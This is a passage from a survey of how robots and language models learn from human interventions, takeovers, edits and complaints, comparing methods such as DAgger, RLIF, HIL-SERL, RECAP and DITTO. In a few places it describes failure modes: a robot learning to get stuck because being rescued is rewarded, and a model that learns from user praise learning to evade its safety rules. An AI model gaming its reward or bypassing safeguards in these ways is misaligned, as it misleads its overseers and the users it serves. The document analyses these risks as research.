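The study also casts doubt on the usual Boltzmann account of why people intervene, in which corrections become more likely as the robot's motion becomes less efficient. A network given only this efficiency measure predicted interventions less accurately than one also given information such as how directly the arm was heading for the goal and how steadily it moved.

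## Demonstrations followed by human takeovers

In a takeover, a person takes control of a robot while it is acting, steers it for a while and then hands control back. Pushing the robot's arm, by contrast, changes its motion while the robot stays in control. Many robots now learn from takeovers after a first round of demonstrations. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, an arm starts each task with 20 successful demonstrations and then practises by itself, while a person corrects it with a SpaceMouse, a knob she can push and twist in any direction.

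A robot can learn both from a person's actions during a takeover and from their judgment that they needed to step in. The earliest methods used only the actions.

### Why copied policies drift

Behaviour cloning trains a policy only on states that the demonstrator reached. Suppose a robot copies someone carrying a cup and tilts it a little too far. The demonstrator never tilted it that far, so the robot has no example of how to straighten it, and its next action is likely to be worse. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps. If ε is 1% and every action after the first mistake is also wrong, the robot makes about 0.5 mistakes on average in 10 steps, but 37 in 100 steps.

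Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those states.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

With enough rounds, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the states the learner visits, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can quickly recover from any mistake, such as tilting a cup, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. In the worst case, when a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping the cup, u grows with T and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

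Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a person providing the correct steering. Plain copying didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and included no examples of how to recover. With DAgger, after 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the copied policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations didn't include what to do right next to one.

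DAgger needs an expert to label every recorded state with the correct action. This is hard for someone who isn't controlling the robot, especially when the right action depends on split-second timing. A later version, HG-DAgger, lets the expert take over whenever she sees fit and trains the robot to copy what she does. This is more natural for her, but the robot still copies her mistakes.

### Learning from the decision to step in

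A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied her would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid such situations. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use this example to argue that a robot should learn from the decision to intervene. Their method gives the robot a reward of

r = −1 for the action just before a takeover, and r = 0 for every other action

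The robot then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that avoids takeovers. The person's actions go into the training data, but the robot doesn't have to imitate them.

This works only if she tends to step in when the robot acts badly. In most of the simulations, the probability of a takeover in state s is

β if Q(s, her action) > Q(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

where Q estimates how well things will go after an action, δ is how much worse the robot's action has to be, and β is typically 0.95. The simulated person's judgement, Q, can be much better than her steering. Like APRIL, RLIF relies on people who can recognise a bad attempt without being able to produce a good one.

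The table shows the results with the weakest simulated experts. A score of 100 is the reference level for walking and hopping. For the pen task, where a robot hand has to turn a pen, the learners' scores are success rates.

| Task | Expert's level | RLIF | RLIF, randomly timed takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 | 54 |
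| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 | 65 |

RLIF far outperformed the experts who corrected it, while both forms of DAgger did worse than behaviour cloning, which used no takeovers. But these experts were weak only at steering, not at judging when to take over. When Luo and colleagues kept the same expert but made the judgement worse, RLIF's walking score fell from 103 to 67 with mediocre judgement and to 34 with poor judgement.

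The takeover penalty alone can't explain why the robot became so much better than the expert. She steps in when her own action would be better than the robot's, so a robot that copied her exactly would give her no reason to step in. The 10 to 50 recordings of expert behaviour that RLIF started with probably helped. But they can't be the whole explanation, because RLIF scored only 19 on walking when it started with the same recordings and takeovers were randomly timed.

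A person also supervised a real Franka arm, starting from five suboptimal demonstrations. After 20 minutes, the arm could fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. This shows that a real person's timing can be good enough, at least on tasks where each attempt lasts no more than five seconds.

### Near-perfect assembly in a few hours

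Apart from human interventions, RLIF has no signal of whether the robot completed the task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which adds a program that detects success. An operator spends about five minutes collecting examples of the finished and unfinished task to train the program. She then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practising, receiving a reward only when the program detects success. She takes over when the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from.

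The system keeps the robot's practice and the human demonstrations in separate stores and draws half of every training batch from each store. Takeovers go into both stores, so the robot trains on them often. Unlike a robot trained with HG-DAgger, it doesn't have to copy them, and it can drop a person's habit if another action leads to success more reliably or sooner.

The table compares the two methods on some of the tasks, with 100 test trials each. HG-DAgger had the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of takeovers.

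| Task | Training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, HG-DAgger | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Mount a shelf's top panel | 1 h | 35% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
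| Hand over an object between arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

These results are remarkable for a few hours of practice on real robots. The robots became faster than the people who taught them because the algorithm gives more weight to earlier rewards. The comparison between HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger doesn't isolate the effect of how they use takeovers, because only HIL-SERL learned from the success signal.

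With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled the dashboard. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, it failed at every task tested. Some tasks don't suit takeovers. To teach a robot to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower, the researchers gave it 30 demonstrations and let it practise alone, and it still succeeded 100% of the time.

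### RECAP: labelling actions by progress

HIL-SERL trains a separate network for each task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied takeovers to a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and its training method, RECAP.

RECAP starts with a value function V, a second network that estimates how many steps remain until success. Each step carries a reward of −1, and failing carries a large penalty. The advantage of an action measures whether things went better than expected over the next N steps:

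advantage = rewards over N steps + V(state after N steps) − V(state now)

Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, so V is −100. If, 10 steps later, it predicts 80 more, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10. If it predicts 95 more instead, the advantage is −5.

RECAP labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "negative" otherwise. It labels all human corrections positive, whatever the value function predicts. The model trains on all the data, with the label included as extra text. When the robot later performs the task, the model receives the "positive" label and so produces the kind of action that went better than expected in the training data.

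Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso with a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes. They compared it with the same pretrained model trained on demonstrations of each task. Practice with RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and the hardest laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on everything except the hardest laundry. The robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight.

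The results show the effect of practice more clearly than the effect of takeovers, because none of the main experiments compares RECAP with and without takeovers on the same task. For box assembly, each of two rounds combined 600 attempts without human help and 360 with takeovers. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without takeovers raised successes per hour by 50%. In a stricter test that required folding a T-shirt with its collar facing up, the robot reached a 97% success rate without takeovers.

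The researchers expect takeovers to correct large mistakes and show the robot new solutions, not to refine its movements. They point out that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts' corrections vary in quality. This variation is a reason to question the decision to label every correction as positive.

### Clumsy rescues and misplaced credit

Labelling every correction as positive is riskier when the robot is hard to steer. *ROVE* (2026) studied takeovers of a humanoid robot, which operators control by moving their bodies and hands. Even skilled operators began takeovers by hesitating, pulling the hand back or adjusting to the robot's posture. A policy trained with HG-DAgger learned this hesitation and performed worse than one trained only on demonstrations.

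ROVE divides each takeover into an adaptation phase and a recovery phase, and applies the penalty for failure when the operator starts to make steady progress. The value function therefore treats the operator's early fumbling as part of the failure and the later movements as part of the success. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. On average, ROVE also did better than RECAP on the two tasks.

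A skilful takeover can also distort what the robot learns. If the robot is about to jam a memory card and the operator takes over and inserts it correctly, the robot's mistake leads to success in the data. Luo and colleagues warn that long takeovers that end in success make HIL-SERL overestimate how well the robot is doing, especially early in training. They found that robots improved faster when operators made specific corrections and let them explore in between.

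*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with two value estimates. The robot gets a bonus for actions that a person took during a takeover, which encourages it to try them. With a single estimate, the bonus would spread to earlier actions, and the robot could learn to get stuck because being rescued is rewarded. Q-OIL therefore adds the bonus only to a second estimate, which uses the first, bonus-free estimate to value everything that happens afterwards. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus loses its influence. The method raised success by 10 to 50% over competing methods in simulation and on real robots.

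A correction can also be partly good and partly bad, as when someone lowers a gripper to the right height but accidentally twists it. *BEE* (2026) points out that SiLRI, an earlier method, adjusts how closely the robot imitates people in each state, but can't make it imitate the height without the twist.

### Correcting a recording

People can correct the robot afterwards instead of rushing to take over. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a person watches a short recording, picks a moment and names a better action, or gives no feedback if every action looks good. The agent also has a rough reward function, which might give points for reaching a destination and a penalty for crashing.

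The agent first learns to value each corrected action above the alternatives by a fixed margin. It then practises with the rough reward while continuing to respect the corrections. Jiang and colleagues expect the person and the reward function to be wrong in different situations, so each can make up for the other's errors. In Atari games and simulated highway driving, combining the two worked better than using either alone. The combination offers less protection when both overlook the same mistake, such as driving too close to the car ahead.

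### Using corrections on new tasks

People would have to take over less often if a robot could apply what it learned from corrections on one task to other tasks. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in simulation, with corrections from a neural network instead of people. They left a pretrained robot policy unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a small "editor" that adjusts the policy's actions. After training on 112 tasks, three versions of the editor raised the average success rate on 18 other tasks from 23% to between 50% and 58%.

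Part of this gain made up for a setting that lowered the robot policy's success rate. The policy normally carries out eight actions before it observes the scene again, but the experiment had it observe again after five. With its usual eight, it succeeded 41% of the time without an editor. Success rates with the editors were still 7 to 17 percentage points higher than that.

Success on new tasks depended heavily on the breadth of the editor's training. An editor trained on only two tasks succeeded 94% of the time on those tasks but 1% of the time on the new ones, far below the success rate without an editor.

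Editors can also spoil attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The two versions whose training penalised large corrections did this in 5 to 6% of attempts, and the third, which could make any correction within a fixed limit, did so in 10%. Repeating an attempt without an editor turned success into failure 2% of the time. When Huang and colleagues halved the trained editors' corrections, all three spoiled fewer attempts and their success rates rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

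Most of the harm occurred on tasks that the robot already solved at least half the time. This fits the geometry of corrections in the previous section, where the closer a motion is to the best one, the smaller a change must be to improve it. The same may hold for human takeovers, but people also hesitate, misjudge the situation and choose different strategies, and this experiment included none of these behaviors.

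### Late takeovers, different operators and silence

RLIF penalises the action just before a takeover, but that action may not be the one that prompted it. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times. Takeovers differed from other times in that the robot had made little or negative progress over the preceding steps.

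They therefore propose a model in which people are likely to take over when

V(state now) − V(state k steps ago) < δ

where V measures how promising a state is. Six learning algorithms came out in the same order with this simulated person as with real people, which was not true when the simulated person reacted to single bad actions. Six algorithms make for a small test, and the researchers had tuned k and δ on data from real people.

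This finding weakens RLIF's account of when people intervene, but the method can still be useful because reinforcement learning passes a penalty back to earlier actions. With a typical discount of 0.99 per step, an action that always leads to a takeover 20 steps later still receives 82% of the penalty. The harder problem is that harmless actions in between are also penalized, and the robot needs many attempts to distinguish them from the action that caused the takeover. One benefit is that a robot can't avoid the penalty by standing still if people step in when progress stalls.

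Operators also differ in how they solve a task. In the same study, people's corrections often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Both strategies can work, but a robot that averages them may reach straight into the object. Operators can also differ in how soon they step in. If one does so at the first wobble and another waits for a real mistake, RLIF will penalise the same wobble under the first operator but not under the second.

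The rate of takeovers also depends on what people think of the robot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier system, Sirius, that treats takeovers as evidence of how much the operator trusts the robot. But people may step in sooner when a robot seems more competent (see the previous section), so an early takeover doesn't always mean distrust.

When a person doesn't take over from a robot, she may approve of what it is doing or she may not be watching. Suppose 10% of the robot's actions are bad, and a person who is watching takes over after 90% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. If she watches all the time, an action she lets pass has about a 1% chance of being bad. If she watches only half the time, that chance rises to about 6%. An action she interrupts has about an 83% chance of being bad either way. Inattention therefore makes takeovers rarer but no less reliable, while making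 their absence much weaker evidence of approval.

RLIF is vulnerable to this because it gives an unwatched mistake the same reward of zero as a perfect action. HIL-SERL and RECAP are better protected because they record whether each attempt succeeded, so the robot can still learn from an unnoticed mistake if it ruins the attempt. But if the robot moves a cup too close to someone's face and still gets it to the table, the attempt counts as a success unless the success criterion covers this. Jiang and colleagues' method has a similar weakness because, in states without a correction, it trains the agent to keep preferring its current choice, whether a person approved of that choice or never saw it.

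Some systems no longer depend on a person to notice every problem. ThriftyDAgger requests human help when a situation appears unfamiliar or risky. UniIntervene++ trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, with a person ready to take over in an emergency. These systems save the person effort but also give them less reason to watch closely, so their silence is weaker evidence that they approve of the robot's actions.

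## Edited text as feedback for language models

Suppose a language model drafts a reply to a customer's complaint, and the draft promises a refund that the company doesn't offer. An employee corrects that sentence, leaves the stiff opening because she is busy, and sends the reply. Her edit shows that she prefers the new text to the draft, but not that she considers it ideal.

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) treats such edits as improvements supplied by the user. (This is Aaron Tucker, not the Tucker of the exoskeleton trials.) As with clicks on search results, the feedback takes no extra effort, because users edit the text for their own purposes.

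### The draft and the edit as a training pair

Their algorithm, CoRLL, repeats five steps:

1. Receive a prompt x.
2. Sample k drafts from the current model and show the user the one with the highest score, y.
3. Receive the user's edited version, ȳ.
4. Store the pair, with ȳ marked as better than y.
5. Adjust the model on a batch of pairs, typically 64, by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO is a common way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward network. It scores a text by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began:

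score(y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current model answers x with y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. The constant β sets the scale of the score and is not the reliability parameter of earlier sections. Putting these scores into the Boltzmann model gives the loss for one pair:

−log σ(score(ȳ) − score(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

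Supervised training would ignore the draft and maximise log π(ȳ|x), as if the edited text were a perfect answer. The difference from DPO matters most for the text the employee didn't change. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens. If the employee changes only the last sentence, every earlier token adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out, so DPO doesn't directly change the probability of the stiff opening. Supervised training makes the opening more likely, although the model wrote it and the employee only tolerated it. If she edits the middle of a text, the cancellation is only partial, because the probability of each later token depends on what comes before it.

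### What carries over from the linear theory

The regret bound keeps its form for any scoring function, including a neural network:

average regret ≤ (L_T + Σ ξ_t) / (αT)

The fraction α and the slack ξ_t mean the same as in web search. L_T is the total loss from ranking drafts and edits in the wrong order, with each mistake weighted by the difference in the user's reward.

This bound is weaker than it seems. If the model always shows its highest-scoring text, it ranks every edit below the draft, so L_T is just the total improvement that users have supplied. The bound then follows almost directly from the definition of α-informative feedback. The main result of the linear theory was that this total grows no faster than √T, and Tucker and his co-workers don't expect a comparable formula for deep networks. Their theorem identifies what a good learner has to achieve, but doesn't show that DPO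 achieves it.

A language model also can't check every possible text to find the one with the highest score, so CoRLL uses the best of k samples. In a small test on film reviews, three samples worked clearly better than one, and nine were little better than three. The larger experiments used one sample to save computation, so the model showed the first text it wrote.

### Experiments with simulated editors

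In these experiments, an expert model simulated the human editor. For each task, the researchers trained the expert on existing human preference data and used its DPO score as the hidden reward. The expert either rewrote the last few tokens of the draft or wrote five new answers, from which the simulator returned the worst one that was still better than the draft. The second method produces weak improvements, but they aren't edits in the usual sense, since the new answer may share no text with the draft.

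The main tasks were summarising Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model and answering as a helpful assistant with a 13-billion-parameter model. The hidden reward rose on both tasks. Summaries could be up to 50 tokens long, and rewriting the last five tokens was enough for the model to learn.

The baseline used standard pairwise comparisons, in which the model wrote two answers and an error-free simulated teacher picked the better one. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time after coactive training and 56% after training on comparisons. For the assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%. As in web search, the test favours supplied improvements, because each one contained text from a better-trained model, while the baseline used only the learner's own drafts. Tucker and colleagues add that developers rarely have to choose between the two, since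 users edit text anyway but have to be asked for comparisons.

The method also tolerated many false improvements. In one version, when none of the expert's answers beat the draft, the simulator returned the best of them anyway. By late in training, more than 35% of the "improved" summaries and more than 45% of the assistant's "improved" answers were worse than the drafts, yet GPT-4's preferences barely changed. These errors arose when the draft was already good, so many were probably small. More data would not cancel out the errors of a person who habitually makes texts worse in the same way, such as by adding jargon to every email.

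### Testing whether an edit is a perfect answer

Tucker's experiments had no supervised baseline, so they can't show whether it is better to treat edits as improvements than as perfect answers. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly. A language model played a user with hidden preferences that depended on the source text, such as bullet points for one kind of article and a question-and-answer format for another. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every preference that applied, while a "weak" user addressed only a random few. The learner trained on 10,000 or 20,000 logged edits, then wrote 200 new texts, which a strong user edited.

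The table shows how much the user still had to change, as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised, edit as perfect answer | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO, edit better than draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
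| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Supervised training worked fairly well when the edits were thorough, but barely helped with the weak user's summaries. This fits the same paper's theory, in which the error bound for supervised training contains a term that more data does not remove. The term grows as users become less likely to turn a draft into the ideal answer. The bound for DPO has no such term, but it requires the logged texts to cover the range of answers that matter.

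DPO was better in three of the four settings and worse than no training in the other. Models trained with it tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, even after tuning, and the researchers cut off the repetitions before scoring. One likely reason for the repetition is that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the edited text and the draft, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the draft's probability falls further. The supervised loss keeps the edited text likely, which may be why adding the two losses worked so well on summaries. Adding them didn't help on emails, so the best way to use an edit seems to depend on the task as well as on how thorough the editor is.

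### DITTO: a few demonstrations and many drafts

DITTO, from Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, combines demonstrations with improvement pairs. It starts with fewer than ten texts that a person has written or thoroughly edited, and assumes that each is better than anything the model writes for the same prompt:

1. Train the model briefly on the demonstrations in the supervised way.
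2. Have the model write several drafts for each prompt.
3. Form pairs. In 70% of them a demonstration beats a current draft, in 20% a demonstration beats a draft from an earlier round, and in 10% a later draft beats an earlier one.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO and return to step 2.

A few texts can therefore produce as many pairs as computing time allows, much as Mehta and Losey's robot generated its own alternatives to each demonstration. The last 10% relies on the same assumption that T-REX used when it ranked attempts by the order in which a learning agent made them.

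The researchers first taught Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write like each of 20 authors of emails, blog posts or news articles, using seven texts per author. GPT-4 then compared texts from two methods at a time and judged which sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average, compared with 65% for supervised training on the same texts and 59% for GPT-4 with the texts in its prompt.

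A second test used human judges. Sixteen volunteers, many of them PhD students familiar with prompting language models, each wrote four demonstration emails, two for each of two tasks. They could start from GPT-4's drafts, and often changed nearly half of the text. They then compared emails written for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
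|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Supervised training on the demonstrations | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no guidance | 27.3% |

DITTO significantly outperformed every other method. People got better emails by giving four examples than by describing what they wanted, although the sample was small and had unusual expertise. DITTO compared the participants' finished emails with Mistral's drafts, not with the GPT-4 drafts they had started from, so it never used information about which phrases they had removed.

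On the emails and blog posts, DITTO's win rate fell from 70% to 57% when the model wrote all its drafts at the start instead of in every round. Removing the pairs of later and earlier drafts lowered the win rate by only two points, so DITTO depends little on the assumption that the model keeps improving.

One of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of drafts to see whether ordinary comparisons could replace the four demonstrations. Training on comparisons of the original model's drafts performed far worse than DITTO. Most of those drafts were so unlike the emails the person wanted that choosing between them gave the model little information about the desired style. The result comes from one person who had a clear style in mind, so it is weak evidence about people who only recognise a good email when they see one.

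The assumption that demonstrations are always better than the model's drafts becomes less true as the model improves. A late draft may be as good as the demonstration, but DITTO still trains the model to avoid it. Training for more than six rounds made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The specialised models also lost some general abilities, and some replied to programming requests that they did not know how to write code. Switching off the personal adjustments for other tasks solved this.

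### Feedback in conversation: ReSpect

Someone chatting with a language model usually can't edit its answer, but may rephrase the request, complain or move on. Early attempts to learn from such reactions relied on crude signals. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tried treating a long reply from the user as approval, but acknowledged that a long reply could also be an angry one.

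*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReSpect, a method in which the model interprets people's reactions itself. A person and a model play a game in which both see the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person describes three to five targets, one step at a time, and the model selects or deselects shapes. After each round of games, the original model rereads the conversations and classifies the person's response to each action as positive or negative. A model that can't tell which shape looks like a bat can still easily understand "Not that one." The player model then trains only on the actions that drew a positive response.

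After initial training on 25 games between people, the model completed 31% of its games. After six rounds of about 330 games each, it completed 82%, and the average game had dropped from 8.9 turns to 6.7. Pairs of people completed all their games. The researchers brought back the original model in the last round to check whether people had merely learned to give clearer instructions. It completed 33%, so nearly all the improvement came from the training.

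Versions that also trained on negative responses did worse. With ten shapes, the model can change its selection in 1,023 ways on each turn. A "no" rules out only one of them, while a "yes" confirms that the model chose well. An edit avoids this problem because it both rejects the draft and supplies a better one.

The game made reactions unusually easy to interpret because each player wanted the right shapes, knew which they were, and saw the model's choice at once. Even so, the classifier was right only a little more than 60% of the time. But it rarely mistook a complaint for approval, which is the most important error to avoid when a model trains only on positive responses.

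### How noisy are complaints?

Everyday conversations are harder to learn from. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of chats and found that feedback was common in long conversations but mostly negative. Praise was rare, and some users gave it when the model got around its own safety rules. A system that learned from all praise would learn to do this too, and Chen's team warns that malicious users could exploit such a system.

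Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini write new answers to requests that had drawn a complaint, either with the complaint in view or from scratch. With complaints from one of the collections, training the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna on the answers informed by complaints raised its score on short, simple questions to 6.86, compared with 6.38 for the answers written from scratch. On longer and more complex tasks, the informed answers lowered Vicuna's score to 23.4, compared with 28.0 for the answers written from scratch and 26.0 without this training. The researchers suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

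Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such studies underrate feedback because language models do the grading. They took 500 good answers and made four faulty versions of each, each with a different kind of error. One kind omitted an essential detail, such as the condition in a database command that limited deletion to inactive accounts, so that the command deleted every account. A model then tried to improve each faulty version with or without simulated feedback that explained the fix. The feedback raised the share of repaired answers from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 49% to 81% for a small one. Telling the models only that something was wrong raised the shares by 3 and 10 percentage points, respectively. On real complaints, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%.

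The researchers next took cases where the answer written with feedback fixed the problem and the one written without it didn't, and asked a strong model which was better. For the large model's answers to real complaints, this judge chose the repaired answer only 34% of the time. It was also biased towards changes of style. In a further test, a model was worse at judging repairs to errors it couldn't have fixed without help, which suggests why the judge failed. A model is therefore a poor judge of whether a complaint was useful if the complaint points out something no model would have noticed.

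This is a serious objection to earlier evaluations, but it doesn't settle whether complaints are good training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers but did not train a model on the complaints. They also discarded about half of the real complaints, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, because these wouldn't apply to other users with the same question. On the real complaints, people agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether an answer had fixed the problem, so those percentages are much less certain than the ones for inserted errors.

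Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train models, and without deciding whether a message was a complaint. Their method computes the probability of each token in the model's answer twice, once normally and once with the user's next message o included in the prompt:

advantage of token i = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

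Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question with a full sentence, and the user objects that she had asked for one word. When the model is given her objection, it assigns a much lower probability to the extra words, so their advantage is negative and training makes them less likely. If she changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

After training on 14,000 real conversations, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on all the tests, though usually by only one to three percentage points. A smaller version rose from 38% to 46% on a test of general helpfulness but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding questions. Everyday conversations therefore contain a usable signal, but a much weaker one than the game with shapes.

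### Edits with outside causes, and users who stop editing

The employee may change "Thursday" to "Friday" in a reply because the warehouse has just called. Friday is better, but the model couldn't have inferred it from the prompt. CoRLL would still store the pair, which doesn't show why the employee made the change. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to prefer certain dates or to invent details that it can't get from the prompt.

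*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each user message into parts and treats them differently. A factual correction changes the model's default behaviour. An optional wish, such as an analogy with cooking, trains a second component that decides when a similar refinement would suit another answer. An unrelated request, such as one for a poem, isn't used for training. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes only that users' interventions improve the next answer on average, because a follow-up may move on to the next part of the task, and people change their minds.

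Tired users cause a different problem. Suppose 40% of drafts have a flaw, and the employee corrects 90% of these in the morning but 30% in the late afternoon. The share of drafts she edits falls from 36% to 12%, although the drafts are no better. Misra's team also proposes minimising the amount of editing, and by that measure the model would seem to have improved greatly. Supervised training would treat every unedited draft as a perfect answer, including the flawed ones. Training on pairs is safer, because an unedited draft paired with itself has no effect on the DPO loss. But the model still learns only about the flaws she corrects.

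Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address a similar problem in feedback from clicks, copies and skips. A lack of reaction doesn't mean that the user disliked an answer, and some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction regardless of quality. Their method therefore estimates both the user's preference and the chance of a reaction.

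### Privacy

Edits and conversations can contain customers' names, medical details or business secrets, and language models can memorise their training data and repeat it to others. Tucker's team notes that researchers have shown this happens with ordinary training, but leaves open whether it also happens with DPO. The team asks companies to make sure users understand how their edits may be used. Training a separate set of adjustments for each person, as DITTO does, would at least keep one user's text out of another's model.

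People have a harder time consenting to feedback they don't notice they are giving. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used their webcams to track where they looked while reading a model's answers. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. A user who never edits or complains could therefore still be training the model, with little way of knowing it.

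## Which feedback teaches most for the effort it asks

People edit a language model's drafts as part of using them, but someone teaching a robot usually has to stop to give feedback, so it matters how much the robot learns from each minute of the teacher's time. Few experiments measure both learning and effort. Simulated teachers can give several kinds of feedback on the same behaviour thousands of times, but they don't get tired or confused as people do. Studies with people can measure effort, but they usually compare only two or three kinds of feedback on short tasks.

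### Six kinds of feedback from a program

Among studies that use simulated teachers, Metz and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They defined six kinds of feedback and generated all of them with a program that knew the true reward function.

| Feedback | What the teacher gives | How the program produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour | Divided the range of true rewards into ten equal bands |
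| Comparison | The better of two stretches | Compared their true rewards, skipping near-ties |
| Demonstration | A stretch of expert behaviour | Had several trained agents act from the same starting point and kept the best result |
| Correction | A better version of the learner's stretch | Paired the same expert stretch with the learner's |
| Description | A score for a type of situation and action | Grouped similar moments and averaged their true rewards |
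| Descriptive preference | The better of two such types | Compared the averages of two groups |

The tests covered ten simulated environments. In six, a body such as a half-cheetah, an ant or a humanoid learns to move, in one a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, and in three a car drives in traffic. For each kind of feedback, a neural network learned a reward function from 10,000 pieces of that feedback, and a new agent then trained on that function.

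Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked best in the swimming task. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In the swimmer and ant tasks, agents trained on feedback did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Comparisons, the standard choice in this field, had no special advantage.

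This ranking depends heavily on how the program generated the feedback. Each description gave the true average reward for a cluster of similar moments, so 10,000 of them come close to a lookup table of the reward function. A person would have to say how much reward a certain knee bend at a certain speed should get, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be hard to collect. The corrections were also unusual, because each was the best that several experts could do, not a small change. They even contained the same expert stretches as the demonstrations, though the learner treated a correction as better than its own attempt and a demonstration as better than random behaviour. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slight improvements from someone who can't do the task well.

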